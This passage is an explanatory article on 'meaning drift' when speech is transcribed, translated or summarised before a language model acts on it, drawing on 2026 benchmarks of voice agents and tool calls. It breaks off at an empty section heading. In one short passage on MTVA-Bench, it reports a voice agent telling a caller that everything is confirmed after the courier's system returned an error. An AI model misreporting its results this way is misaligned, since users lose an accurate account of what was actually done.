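# Preserving user intent when a model's input is transcribed, translated or paraphrased first

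## What can happen to a request before the model reads it

Many AI products use other software to process a person's request before the language model reads it. A phone assistant turns speech into text. A chatbot may translate a Turkish question into English, an image generator may rewrite a short prompt into a longer one, and a coding assistant may replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary. The model then works from the resulting text, often without access to the original. If the meaning has changed, the model can follow that text exactly and still do the wrong thing.

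The *principal* is the person whose instructions the model should carry out, usually the user. *Intent* is what the principal wants done, including any limits on how to do it. For example, "find me a train, but don't pay for it yet" contains a task and a limit. *Preprocessing* is any step that changes the principal's words before the model reads them. *Meaning drift* is a difference in meaning between what the principal expressed and what the model received. It doesn't include mistakes the principal makes in speaking or the model makes in reading an accurate transcript, though all three may look the same to the user.

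A request passes from the principal through preprocessing to the model, which then acts on it. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) describes this chain for voice assistants as speech, speech recognition, language model and "structured action", meaning a command in a fixed format that other software can execute. The paper judges the chain by whether the action matches the original request. A *cascade* is a system in which one model's output is the next model's only input. The alternative for speech is a *direct-audio model*, a language model that takes in the sound itself.

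### How each step writes its text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, describe a common design for software that turns speech into text. An encoder converts the sound, in slices ten milliseconds apart, into a series of numerical representations. A decoder then writes the transcript one letter or word fragment at a time, and each choice depends on both the sound and the text already written. The probability of a transcript y₁ … yₙ given the audio X is the product of the terms p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X). The decoder is therefore "essentially a conditional language model", and it has learned from its training transcripts which words tend to follow which. After "do not cancel the 9 am", the word "flight" is a likely continuation even if a door slams while the user says it.

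The strength of this pull depends on the system's design. According to *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), the oldest systems still in use map audio straight to characters with no language model, so they can spell out strings that are not words. Systems like OpenAI's Whisper learn a language model implicitly from their training transcripts, and the newest feed the sound into a large language model already trained on text alone. Both kinds tend to transcribe unclear sounds as ordinary words. *NLE* (2026), a paper on faster transcription, warns that the newest systems can write plausible but incorrect content when the acoustic evidence is weak or ambiguous; in extreme cases, they invent phrases that match nothing in the audio.

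A speech recognizer may also consider several candidate sentences before choosing one. Jurafsky and Martin call the ranked set an n-best list. *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition(ASR) models* (Pulikodan, K and colleagues, 2025) points out that in many applications the full list may not be accessible to the next component. If "thirty" narrowly beats "thirteen", the language model then receives only "thirty", with no sign that the two were close.

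Machine translation works in much the same way, but its input is a sentence in another language instead of sound. The system learns from large collections of paired sentences and then generates its translation word by word. People judge the result on adequacy (whether it keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads well), and a translation can do well on one but poorly on the other. Older statistical systems used a separate component for each. According to a University of Toronto (2026) lecture, a language model supplied fluent word order while a translation model kept the output consistent with the source. Neural systems usually predict the translation directly, without that division. The encyclopedia article *Machine Translation* (2026) describes the output as increasingly fluent but at risk of containing text "not licensed by the input".

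Even a good translator has to make choices that the speaker left open. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Machine Translation* that Spanish, Chinese and Japanese allow speakers to omit pronouns that English requires. The system therefore has to work out who did what and insert a "he" or a "they". Mandarin nouns do not mark plurals, so a Mandarin request to delete a file may read the same as a request to delete several. The translator has to choose "the file" or "the files", and the English sentence doesn't show that a choice was made. Translation can also remove distinctions, as when Mandarin *gege* (older brother) and *didi* (younger brother) both become "brother".

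The tool that paraphrases or summarizes a request is typically a general language model instructed to rewrite or shorten text. It generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution that depends on the source text and the tokens so far, so the same request can come out differently each time. A paraphrase is supposed to change the wording and keep the meaning. A summary has to leave things out, so whatever produces it must decide what the model reading it can do without. An agent can therefore lose a standing instruction during compaction, when a summary replaces a long conversation.

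This output is fluent because a model learns what well-formed sentences look like from its whole training set and can use that knowledge whatever the input. Accuracy depends on the particular input, so when that input is noisy or ambiguous, accuracy suffers first and the grammar may not suffer at all.

### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recognizer is its word error rate. An evaluator lines up the transcript with a correct one, finds the smallest number of word edits that separates them, and computes

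word error rate = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) ÷ words actually spoken.

Word error rate counts inserted words as errors, so it can exceed 100%. If someone says "stop" and the transcript reads "stop at the shop", the three added words make the rate 300%. Jurafsky and Martin report that the best systems of about 2023 and 2024 had error rates of 1.4% on clearly read English audiobooks and 25.5% on dinner-party conversation picked up by distant microphones.

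The measure is easy to compute but captures little about meaning. For example, a user might give an assistant the seven-word instruction "Do not cancel the 9 am flight".

| Transcript | Edits | Word error rate | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do cancel the 9 am flight | 1 deletion | 1/7, about 14% | reversed |
| Do not cancel 9 am flight | 1 deletion | 1/7, about 14% | none |
| Do not cancel the 5 am flight | 1 substitution | 1/7, about 14% | protects the wrong flight |
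| Don't cancel the 9 am flight | 1 substitution, 1 deletion | 2/7, about 29% | none |

A harmless transcript gets the worst score here. Evaluators usually standardize contractions before counting errors, which would remove the errors in the last row, but this would not distinguish the lost "not" from the lost "the". Pulikodan and colleagues object that the formula treats every word alike. Jurafsky and Martin say that researchers would generally like a measure that gives content words such as "Tuesday" more weight than function words such as "of", but have struggled to agree on one that works in every application. That weighting would not help with the flight request, because grammarians usually class "not" as a function word. Negations and numbers are short, common words, but changing one can change the meaning of a whole command.

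### What a later model can and cannot recover

A capable enough language model can sometimes repair a transcript. "Book a table fore two" contains a wrong word, but only one sensible request could have produced it, so the information has survived the error. When opposite requests produce the same transcript, the model can't tell from the text alone which one the user meant. For example, a recognizer writes "Do cancel the 9 am flight" when it drops the "not" from "Do not cancel the 9 am flight", and also when a user emphatically wants the flight cancelled. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) gives the general principle that information disappears when different messages become the same message.

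The transcript "Do cancel the 9 am flight" still contains a small clue to the error, because people seldom begin a request with "Do cancel" and a careful reader might wonder about it. If a second preprocessing step polishes the transcript into "Cancel the 9 am flight", it removes that clue and makes the sentence look better.

The mathematical statement of this is the *data-processing inequality*. It uses mutual information, I(X;Y), which measures how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X on average. Suppose X influences Y and Y influences Z, with no other route from X to Z. Then

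I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z).

Here X is what the principal said, Y is the transcript and Z is anything the language model makes of the transcript. Processing the transcript cannot add information about what the principal said. Xie writes in *Data-processing, Fano*, a set of university lecture slides, that "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference" and gives a short proof. The information that Y and Z jointly hold about X equals both I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) and I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y). The last term is zero because Z adds nothing about X once Y is known. I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Y) must be at least as large as I(X;Z).

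The argument holds however good the later model is. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, uses the inequality to derive a ceiling on reliability that holds for every architecture and model size. *EvA* (2026), a paper on audio models, similarly notes that further training of the later stage can improve its use of the evidence it receives, but does not restore acoustic evidence lost earlier.

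Losing information before the model reads a request may not matter. Someone estimating a coin's bias from a series of tosses needs only the number of tosses and the number of heads, not their order. Whether a transcript keeps enough information likewise depends on the task. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) defines "acoustic surplus" as the information the audio holds about the right answer minus the information the transcript holds about it. This surplus should be close to zero for a factual question, but it may be large for "oh great, another meeting", because the transcript leaves out the tone that conveys the sarcasm.

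The other qualification is that there may be a second route. If the model can also consult the user's calendar, an earlier message or the original recording, it has evidence that never passed through the transcript. *EvA* makes a similar point about two parallel audio encoders, which together carry at least as much information as either alone. Majumdar uses the term "resolvable gap" for the part of the shortfall that extra context could remove. Asking the user a clarifying question is one way to close this gap.

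General knowledge does not count as a second route in this sense. A model may have information showing that travellers cancel flights more often than they ask an assistant to leave one alone. This improves its guesses about travellers in general, but it isn't evidence of what this traveller said, and it will mislead the model when the request is unusual.

### Weighing a transcript against its context

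Bayes' rule says how to combine the transcript with everything else the model knows:

P(said | transcript) = P(transcript | said) × P(said) ÷ P(transcript).

P(said) is the *prior*, how likely the request was before anyone looked at the transcript. P(transcript | said) is the *likelihood*, how often the recognizer would produce this transcript if the person had made that request. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) apply the same reasoning to typing errors in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*. If someone types "acress", "across" is a slightly more probable correction than "actress", judging by typical slips and how common each word is. But in the context "stellar and versatile acress whose combination…", the neighbouring words "versatile" and "whose" alone favour "actress" by a factor of about two hundred, so "actress" becomes the more probable correction when the calculation includes them.

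Context does not always override the transcript so easily. In an invented example, a user asks a voice assistant to order chairs, and the transcript reads "thirty". The recognizer writes "thirty" for 95% of spoken "thirty" and for 10% of spoken "thirteen". The user's calendar shows a meeting of thirteen people, which makes "thirteen" 70% likely before the model reads the transcript. To keep the calculation simple, "thirteen" and "thirty" are the only possibilities.

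- "Thirteen", written as "thirty": 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.070
- "Thirty", written as "thirty": 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285

The probability that the user said "thirteen" is 0.070 ÷ (0.070 + 0.285), or about 20%. The calendar is fairly strong evidence for "thirteen", but the transcript from a fairly good recognizer outweighs it. If the context had given "thirteen" a prior probability of 95%, the two products would be 0.095 and 0.0475, and the answer would be about 67%. "Thirteen" becomes the more likely word when its prior exceeds roughly 90%, because the context has to outweigh a transcript that favours "thirty" by 9.5 to 1.

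Even at 67%, a model that silently changes the order to thirteen will be wrong one time in three. Spelling correctors have long had this problem. Jurafsky and Martin report that simple ones overcorrect by replacing rare but correct words, such as names, with more common ones, and that more careful ones make a change only when the alternative is better by a set margin. A language model at the end of a cascade usually has less information than this calculation assumes. A bare transcript doesn't include the 95% and 10% figures, so the model must guess how far to trust the word "thirty".

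### Visible and silent damage

*Visible damage* leaves text that is clearly broken. If "Do not cancel the 9 am flight" is transcribed as "do knot can sell the nine a m fly", the model can try to reconstruct the request or ask the user to repeat it. *Silent damage* leaves a plausible but different request, such as "Cancel the 9 am flight", and nothing in the text itself gives the model a reason to hesitate.

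A spell checker can catch "graffe" because it isn't in the dictionary. It has a much harder time with "fifteen minuets", because "minuets" is a real word, and so any word in the text might be the mistake. Jurafsky and Martin cite estimates that between 25% and 40% of spelling errors are of this kind. Transcription and translation software makes similar errors. As the software improves, it may make fewer errors in total, but the share that are hard to spot probably rises, because a stronger language model turns unclear input into proper sentences.

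Detecting silent damage requires something to compare the text with. The order for thirty chairs looks odd only next to a calendar entry for thirteen people. The principal is the best check, because only the principal knows what the request was, but many systems give the principal no way to check the text. Someone who needs a translation into English may not be able to judge the English, and someone talking to a smart speaker never sees the transcript.

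## Spoken commands that become tool calls

A voice assistant acts by writing *tool calls*. A tool is a function in other software, such as the program that controls a thermostat. A call names the function and supplies its input values, or *arguments*. For example, "Set the temperature to 22" becomes `set_temp(22)`. The thermostat receives only the call, so a recognition error affects the thermostat only if it changes the call.

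In October 2026 Wang and colleagues published SpeechEvalX, a test of which errors do that. They started with 594 English commands from two existing collections. For 540 of them the right response is a single tool call, and for the other 54 it is to make no call. Three speech recognizers transcribed the audio, and a small open language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, turned each transcript into a call or declined to make one. The main score is

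joint call accuracy = (correct calls + correct decisions not to call) ÷ all commands.

A call is correct only if it names the right tool and gives the right arguments.

| Transcript | Word error rate | Right tool | Right arguments, given the right tool | Joint call accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct text | – | 91.3% | 89.5% | 82.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 86.9% | 85.1% | 74.9% |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 86.1% | 83.9% | 73.2% |
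| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 71.9% |

The model got 105 commands wrong even with correct text. Paraformer's transcripts raised that number to 167. Whisper's raised it to 149, although Whisper made only about one error for every sixteen words.

### Matched edits

These totals don't show which errors caused the failures, because a bad transcript may contain several. Wang and colleagues therefore also took correct transcripts and introduced one error at a time. In their example, one edit to "Set the temperature to 22" changes "the" to "a", and another changes "22" to "32". Each edit substitutes one word out of five, so both transcripts have a word error rate of 20%. The first still leads to set_temp(22), which is what the user requested, but the second leads to set_temp(32).

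The researchers sorted words by their role in the command. Five roles are relevant to the action: numbers, entities (named people, places, products and so on), negations, intent cues (words that determine which tool to call, if any) and other argument values. Two more serve as controls: function words such as "the", and all remaining words. All comparisons between roles use the same 210 commands, in which the researchers could make one clear edit for each role.

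An edit *harms* a command if the model gets it right from the correct transcript and wrong from the edited one. Occasionally the reverse happens and the edit *rescues* a command. The effect of each kind of edit is then

paired loss = (harmed − rescued) ÷ number of commands.

For negations this is (58 − 4) ÷ 210, or 25.7 percentage points.

| Role of the edited word | Harmed | Rescued | Paired loss (points) | 95% interval |
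|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 | 20.0 to 31.9 |
| Number | 51 | 5 | 21.9 | 16.7 to 27.6 |
| Entity | 40 | 4 | 17.1 | 12.4 to 22.4 |
| Intent cue | 30 | 4 | 12.4 | 8.1 to 17.1 |
| Other argument value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 | 5.7 to 13.8 |
| Function word (control) | 8 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.5 to 5.7 |
| Other (control) | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | −0.5 to 3.8 |

The intervals for negations and numbers overlap a good deal, so it isn't clear which is worse. The gap between the important words and the controls is much larger, with averages of 17.3 and 2.1 points. Paired loss also leaves out commands the model got wrong from the start. A model that ignores the word "not" in a correct transcript will lose little when the word disappears, so a low loss on negations isn't always a good sign.

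The matched edits are artificial, and a real recognizer may rarely confuse "22" with "32", but the three recognizers' actual errors follow roughly the same pattern. The action failed in 20 of the 42 cases where the transcript contained a negation error (48%), 35 of the 104 with a number error (34%), and 19 of the 201 with a function-word error (9%). Some transcripts contained several errors, so these percentages do not isolate the effect of any one error. The counts suggest that recognizers make their most harmful mistakes fairly seldom and less harmful ones often, which helps explain why an average over all words is a poor guide to whether the action will succeed.

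### The right tool with the wrong value

Across all seven roles, the edits harmed 216 commands. Wang and colleagues sorted the resulting failures by what was wrong with the model's output.

| Failure | Commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument value | 103 | 47.7% |
| Missing or invalid arguments | 48 | 22.2% |
| Wrong tool | 42 | 19.4% |
| Wrong decision on whether to call a tool | 17 | 7.9% |
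| Unreadable output | 6 | 2.8% |

A failure went in the first row only if it fit none of the other four. So in those 103 cases, the model produced a readable call to the right tool with all the right fields, and the only error was a wrong value in one or more of them.

Such a call is hard to notice because it passes the usual software checks. If a call lacks a required argument, the program returns an error and the assistant can try again. But a thermostat that accepts whole numbers from 10 to 35 will accept 32. The log shows a successful call, and the user may not find out until the room gets hot.

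Some values are easier to check, such as tracking numbers. A tracking number with one wrong digit will often match no parcel, so the courier's system returns an error. But the user may still not learn of it. *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a call in which the recognizer gets one digit of a tracking number wrong, the courier's system returns an error, and the agent tells the caller that everything is confirmed.

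Wrong argument values are also the most common failure in some commercial systems. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted written tool-calling tasks into synthetic speech and identified cases where a model succeeded with the text but failed with the audio. Wrong values made up 57.2% of these failures for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live and 54.3% for OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5. Both models process audio directly, so skipping transcription does not remove the problem.

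The same two models had many more failures in deciding whether to call a tool at all (25.8% and 37.4%). The survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can choose the correct tool and still be wrong to act. If a user says "we should cancel that flight" to someone else in the room, an assistant that cancels it has understood the words and picked the right function, but the user wasn't asking it to act.

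### Other languages and accents

SpeechEvalX covers a narrow range of conditions. The commands are in English, most of the speech is synthetic, and each command needs at most one call. The two language models date from 2024 and have only seven and eight billion parameters. The second, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave similar results to the first, with losses of 23.3 points for negations, 19.0 for numbers and between 1.0 and 3.3 for the controls. These results are still weak evidence about larger models or other languages.

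For speakers of many languages, the losses are probably much greater. In *VoiceAgentBench*, one of the two collections that SpeechEvalX draws on, Jain, Shukla and colleagues (2025) tested models on more than 6,000 synthetic spoken requests in English and six Indian languages. In their cascades, Whisper transcribed the speech and one of three open language models made the tool calls. When they replaced Whisper's transcripts with the correct text for the five Indian languages other than Hindi, the average score for filling in arguments rose by at least 24 points for every model and every type of task they compared. On the simplest tasks, where the model had only one tool to use, Gemma 3 27B's score rose from 41.2% to 79.6%.

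Both runs used the same language model, so transcription accounts for the loss of nearly half of what it could do with these requests. Switching to IndicConformer, a recognizer built for Indian languages, raised Gemma's score on the same tasks to 63.2%. Jain and colleagues estimate that the switch recovered about 40–55% of the loss in most of the languages. A company that tests its assistant only in English could easily miss this loss or blame the language model for it.

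Accents can have a similar effect within one language. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve voice systems, seven of them cascades, in simulated customer-service calls. Giving the caller a French accent lowered the cascades' task completion rate by 10 points on average, and by 17 for the worst-affected cascade. Adding coffee-shop noise increased the average drop to 19 points. The accented speech was synthetic, so the results for real French speakers may differ.

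### Newer and larger models

A stronger language model may repair more transcription errors from context, but not a "32" that makes as much sense as the "22" the user said. Several tests from 2026 use recent commercial models. *Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested computer-operating agents on spoken instructions full of file names, paths and numbers, which recognizers tend to get wrong. In one set of 60 tasks, the agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, and only the source of its instructions changed. It scored 36.4% when it read the original script. When it instead read transcripts of a synthetic voice speaking that script, its score depended on the recognizer. With transcripts by Parakeet, a dedicated recognizer, it scored 24.2%, about a third lower. With transcripts by Gemini, a general model that accepts audio, it scored 40.8%, which is no worse than with the script, given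 the variation between runs.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 use the user's workspace to repair technical terms in Parakeet's transcripts. On 15 tasks whose workspaces held plenty of relevant material, the repairs raised the score from 40.6% to 52.5%. On a wider set of 50 tasks, they barely changed the final score, although the repaired transcripts preserved considerably more of what the tasks required. The agent often failed these tasks for other reasons.

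*MTVA-Bench* tests the language model on its own by giving it text throughout. Mishra and colleagues, who work at the voice company Smallest AI, simulated 490 phone calls in seven languages and tested seven models, including GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.6-flash. Six of the seven earned 82–89% of the available points for choosing the right tool. The range was 65–78% for correct argument values and 42–73% for achieving what the caller had asked for. Only ten of the scenarios contain deliberately garbled words, so recognition errors can't explain most of the lost points. Filling in values correctly is evidently hard for these models even with a good transcript, and a damaged one makes it harder.

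Voice agents that take in sound directly also do much worse than text agents. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a text agent running GPT-5 completed 85% of customer-service tasks, while three commercial voice agents completed 31–51% with clear audio and 26–38% with noise, accents and interruptions. Mishearing doesn't account for the whole gap. The text agent had time to reason before replying, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason that way, completed only 54%. When the researchers examined 91 failed calls, they traced 26 to transcription errors by the agent and 29 to faulty logic. But the transcription errors tended to come early. Agents misheard a name or email address while checking the caller's identity, sometimes even after the caller had spelled it out, and could then do nothing else.

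*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tests little more than this step. An agent phones a cooperative simulated caller, asks for a missing piece of information, and has to record it exactly. A text agent succeeded on all 200 tasks. Voice agents running recent models from OpenAI, Google and xAI got 14–41% of the tasks right in all three sound conditions tested. Their success rate was 60% for dates but about 2% for medication names, probably because a date has to fit a familiar format and a drug name can be almost any string of syllables. Requiring the agent to have values spelled out and to read them back raised success by 14–31 percentage points and lengthened calls by 21–28 seconds.

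### Measures that weigh errors by their effect

Bogavelli and colleagues point out that a confirmation code with one wrong character is useless, yet would score almost perfectly on word error rate. They instead had a language model check whether each key entity in the caller's speech, such as a code, name or date, was transcribed correctly. Across their seven cascades, accuracy on these entities correlated very strongly with the share of tasks completed (0.93, where 1 is perfect). But seven is a small sample, and the cascades differed in their language models as well as their speech recognizers, so some of the correlation may have other causes.

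Other researchers have proposed similar measures. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses an *entity error rate*, which counts a name or medical term as correct only if every word is right. *Interactive ASR* (2026) has a language model judge each sentence as a whole and pass it if the main intent and the critical entities are preserved.

Pulikodan and colleagues proposed an *answer error rate*, the share of answers that change in meaning when they are based on the transcript instead of the correct text. One language model writes questions about the correct text, a second answers them from each version, and a third judges which pairs of answers differ in meaning. On recordings of political speeches, the smallest version of Whisper had a word error rate of 44.1%, against 17.8% for a rival system, wav2vec2-large. Their answer error rates were much closer, at 47.2% and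 43.7%, perhaps because both systems tended to fail on the same rare words.

However, an answer can change without affecting the task. Chiba and colleagues divide each task's instructions into the smallest requirements that its grader scores separately, and a language model judges which of these survive in the transcript. They then calculate the grade an ideal agent could still earn from the surviving requirements, as a share of what it could earn from all of them. They call this *native projection*.

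Suppose a user asks an agent to email the March report to Dana as a PDF. The grader gives half the marks for the right file and half for the right format, but none if the email goes to the wrong person. The transcript has "Diana" instead of "Dana". Two of the three requirements survive, so a simple count gives 67%. Native projection gives 0%, because an agent working from this transcript can't earn any marks. A third method, *Shapley retention*, divides the final grade among the requirements by their average contribution to it. Here the recipient is worth half and the other two a quarter each, so the transcript scores 50%.

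Chiba and colleagues compared these measures with how well the agent did across 500 combinations of a task and a way of delivering the instructions.

| Measure | What it takes into account | Correlation with the agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic distance | How far apart the two texts are in meaning | 0.218 |
| Word error rate | Every word equally | 0.220 |
| Answer error rate | Answers to questions about the text | 0.286 |
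| Simple count | Share of requirements that survive | 0.349 |
| Shapley retention | Surviving requirements, weighted by credit | 0.399 |
| Native projection | Grade still achievable | 0.466 |

Even 0.466 is a modest correlation, since agents also fail for reasons unrelated to the transcript. Correlations were higher when the researchers averaged over all the tasks to compare whole interfaces, at 0.916 for answer error rate and 0.870 for native projection. With only ten interfaces, that difference is too small to mean much, so someone choosing a recognizer could use either metric. Native projection is more useful for finding the particular commands that will go wrong, but it requires a detailed grading scheme for every task. The comparison left out safety tasks because a transcript that loses a harmful request can improve the agent's score.

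Wang and colleagues ran another kind of test of whether a word's role matters. They trained a simple statistical model to predict which edits would make the agent fail, and gave it more information in stages. They scored its predictions by ROC-AUC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen edit that caused a failure than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. With only basic facts, such as the edit's size and type, the model scored 0.62. Adding two measures of the change in meaning raised the score to 0.70, a yes-or-no label for whether the edit touched an important word raised it to 0.73, and the word's exact role raised it to 0.78. The last gain is small but probably real, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.08.

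This predictor can't run inside a working assistant because its inputs describe how the transcript differs from what the user said, and the assistant has only the transcript. Other measures based on a correct transcript can also help a developer choose a recognizer or decide what to test, but they can't flag a bad transcript as it arrives. An assistant that receives "Set the temperature to 32" can tell only that the command contains a number and that errors in numbers are often serious, so it has reason to read the number back to the user.

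## Spoken questions in Korean: transcript or direct audio

If a speech recognizer mistranscribes a question, the language model may correctly answer a different question from the one the user asked. The user will often not notice, because people mostly ask questions when they don't know the answer. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, measured how much recognition errors worsen answers to spoken questions in Korean.

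The researchers took 1,500 questions from KorQuAD, which pairs each question with a passage containing the answer. A synthetic voice read the questions aloud, and the researchers added background noise at seven levels. At +20 decibels (dB) the speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. Whisper large-v3 transcribed the questions, and four language models answered them using the transcript and the passage. The passage was always correct written text, so errors could only enter through the question. The researchers left out questions containing digits, which largely excludes one of the most harmful kinds of error in SpeechEvalX.

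They scored answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer. They scored transcripts by *character error rate*, which works like word error rate but counts characters, because Korean word boundaries are often unclear.

### One wrong syllable

Korean writing groups letters into syllable blocks, each counted as one character. Many words of Chinese origin consist of one-syllable parts with their own meanings, so changing a single syllable can easily produce another real word. In Jung and Choi's example, the user asks "What was the calendar of the Qing dynasty?" and the transcript has "the first dynasty" instead. The paper translates the example into English, but the Korean words were probably *Cheong-nara* (Qing dynasty) and *cheot-nara* (first country). Only the last consonant of the first syllable differs, and Korean speakers pronounce *cheot-nara*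 roughly as "cheon-nara", which makes the two even harder to tell apart.

Jung and Choi found 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character. The error was in a content word in 88% of them. In the rest, it was in a particle, a short ending that marks a noun's role in the sentence. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the four models, had an F1 of 0.647 on these transcripts, compared with 0.819 on the full set of questions in correct text. Some of the 1,206 questions may have been hard anyway, so the difference isn't an exact measure of the effect of one wrong character. The model still gave exactly the right answer for 53% of these transcripts, perhaps because the passage often made the intended question clear.

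### Stronger models, same transcripts

| | Correct text | Clean speech | +5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB | Share of correct-text score kept at −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character error rate | – | 3% | 7% | 26% | 50% | – |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.636 | 0.556 | 0.469 | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.819 | 0.813 | 0.795 | 0.666 | 0.518 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.849 | 0.841 | 0.824 | 0.710 | 0.580 | 68% |
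| EXAONE-3.5-32B | 0.870 | 0.863 | 0.839 | 0.718 | 0.586 | 67% |

At +5 dB, every model kept about 96–97% of the F1 it had achieved with correct text. At −10 dB, the average was about 67%. The weakest model, SOLAR, kept the largest share, which suggests that better language skills don't repair these transcripts. Jung and Choi conclude that the main bottleneck is the information lost in transcription, which no later model can recover from the text alone. A stronger model is still useful. EXAONE scored higher with a quarter of the characters wrong than SOLAR did with perfect text.

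All four models date from 2024 or earlier. In *FormBharo*, Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026) tested much newer ones on Hindi. They built a phone agent that enrols mothers in a health programme by filling in a form, and tested it with answers recorded by five women. Some of the recordings were made in noisy surroundings or far from the microphone. With correct text, the six best models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each filled in at least 99.4% of the fields correctly. With transcripts from the Nova-3 speech recognizer, all six fell to 84–87%.

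With two other recognizers, these models mostly reached 85–93%, but GLM-5.1 dropped to 59% on one recognizer's transcripts, even though the other five models did well on them. The choice of model can therefore matter a great deal, but even the best ones lost at least 6 points. A strong model can probably do little to correct errors in names and phone numbers, because the rest of the conversation seldom shows what they should be.

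### Warning the model about errors

Jung and Choi also tried telling the model in the prompt that the question came from speech recognition and might contain errors. This note ended "Please infer the original intent in your answer." Averaged over the seven noise levels, the scores of the two 32-billion-parameter models changed by less than 0.006 in either direction when the note was added. Qwen2.5-7B's F1 fell by 0.008. SOLAR's F1 fell by 0.037, and its share of exactly correct answers fell by 3.5 percentage points.

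The note probably failed because it doesn't identify the wrong word or what the user actually said. "The first dynasty" looks no more suspicious with the note than without it. The models may also have already been repairing the obvious errors without being told to.

A warning can also lead a model to "correct" words that were right. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to fix transcripts without the audio. It introduced errors into 13–32% of its own correct transcripts and 4–18% of those from a separate recognizer. For example, it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". When it also had the recording, the rates fell to 1–3% and 3–7%. Some of these errors were only differences in spelling, and the instructions with and without audio differed. A second model, Voxtral, rarely changed anything. *Voice Memory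 for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) also reports that strong language models tend to over-correct transcripts that are already nearly right.

The task in these studies was to correct a transcript, while Jung and Choi prompted for an answer, so over-correction is only a possible explanation for SOLAR's losses. The longer prompt may simply have interfered with the model's ability to answer.

A frontier model might make better use of the warning, since it knows more and can reason about alternatives before it answers. Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) give some reason for doubt in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, where reasoning did little to offset changes in wording. They tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 164 maths problems with reasoning switched on and off. Replacing random letters in the problems lowered accuracy by 7.3 points without reasoning and had no measurable effect with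 it. Rewording the problems as casual speech lowered accuracy by 6.4 points without reasoning and 5.5 with it. However, the reworded problems were written text with no recognition errors, and much larger models may behave differently.

With the Qing question, a strong model could work out what the user meant from the passage, which is about the Qing calendar. If the passage described several dynasties, the model would still be guessing. More evidence from the recognizer would probably help more than a warning. Kudryavtsev and colleagues note that prompting a model to correct a single transcript mostly makes the transcript worse, while researchers report gains from systems trained on a recognizer's list of candidate transcripts.

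### Giving the model the audio

Jung and Choi then gave the spoken questions, without a transcript, to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an audio model whose language component is based on Qwen2.5-7B. They compared it with the cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B.

| F1 | Clean | +5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.813 | 0.795 | 0.761 | 0.666 | 0.518 |
| Direct audio | 0.850 | 0.840 | 0.814 | 0.735 | 0.630 |
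| Difference | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.069 | 0.112 |

The direct-audio model did better at every noise level, but not all of the difference comes from avoiding transcription. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.819 when it read the correct text, below the direct-audio model's 0.850 from clean speech, so the two language components are evidently not equivalent. The gap also grew under noise, which is better evidence that avoiding transcription helps. At −10 dB the direct-audio model kept 74% of its clean-speech score, and the cascade kept 64%.

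One likely reason is that the direct-audio model has the passage while it processes the question. Whisper transcribes the word as "Qing" or "first" without the passage, and the language model receives only the word Whisper produced.

Members of the same team later made a better-matched comparison in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026). They trained both kinds of system on the same written examples to convert English commands into structured actions. The two did about equally well when given correct text, so differences on speech mostly reflect how they handle sound. In one example, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the cascade produced an instruction to deactivate the feet, while the direct-audio model correctly chose to lower the heat. In another, "Turn off the screen brightness" became "turn off this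 room privately", and the cascade switched off a privacy mode.

On a set of smart-home commands with background chatter as loud as the speaker, the larger direct-audio model got 55% completely right, compared with 45% for the cascade. The results were more mixed for exact details such as names and dates. When a user asked for rap music, Whisper transcribed the request correctly and the cascade chose rap, while the direct-audio model chose rock. A transcript specifies the exact word, and a developer can check it afterwards.

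### Comparisons with other models

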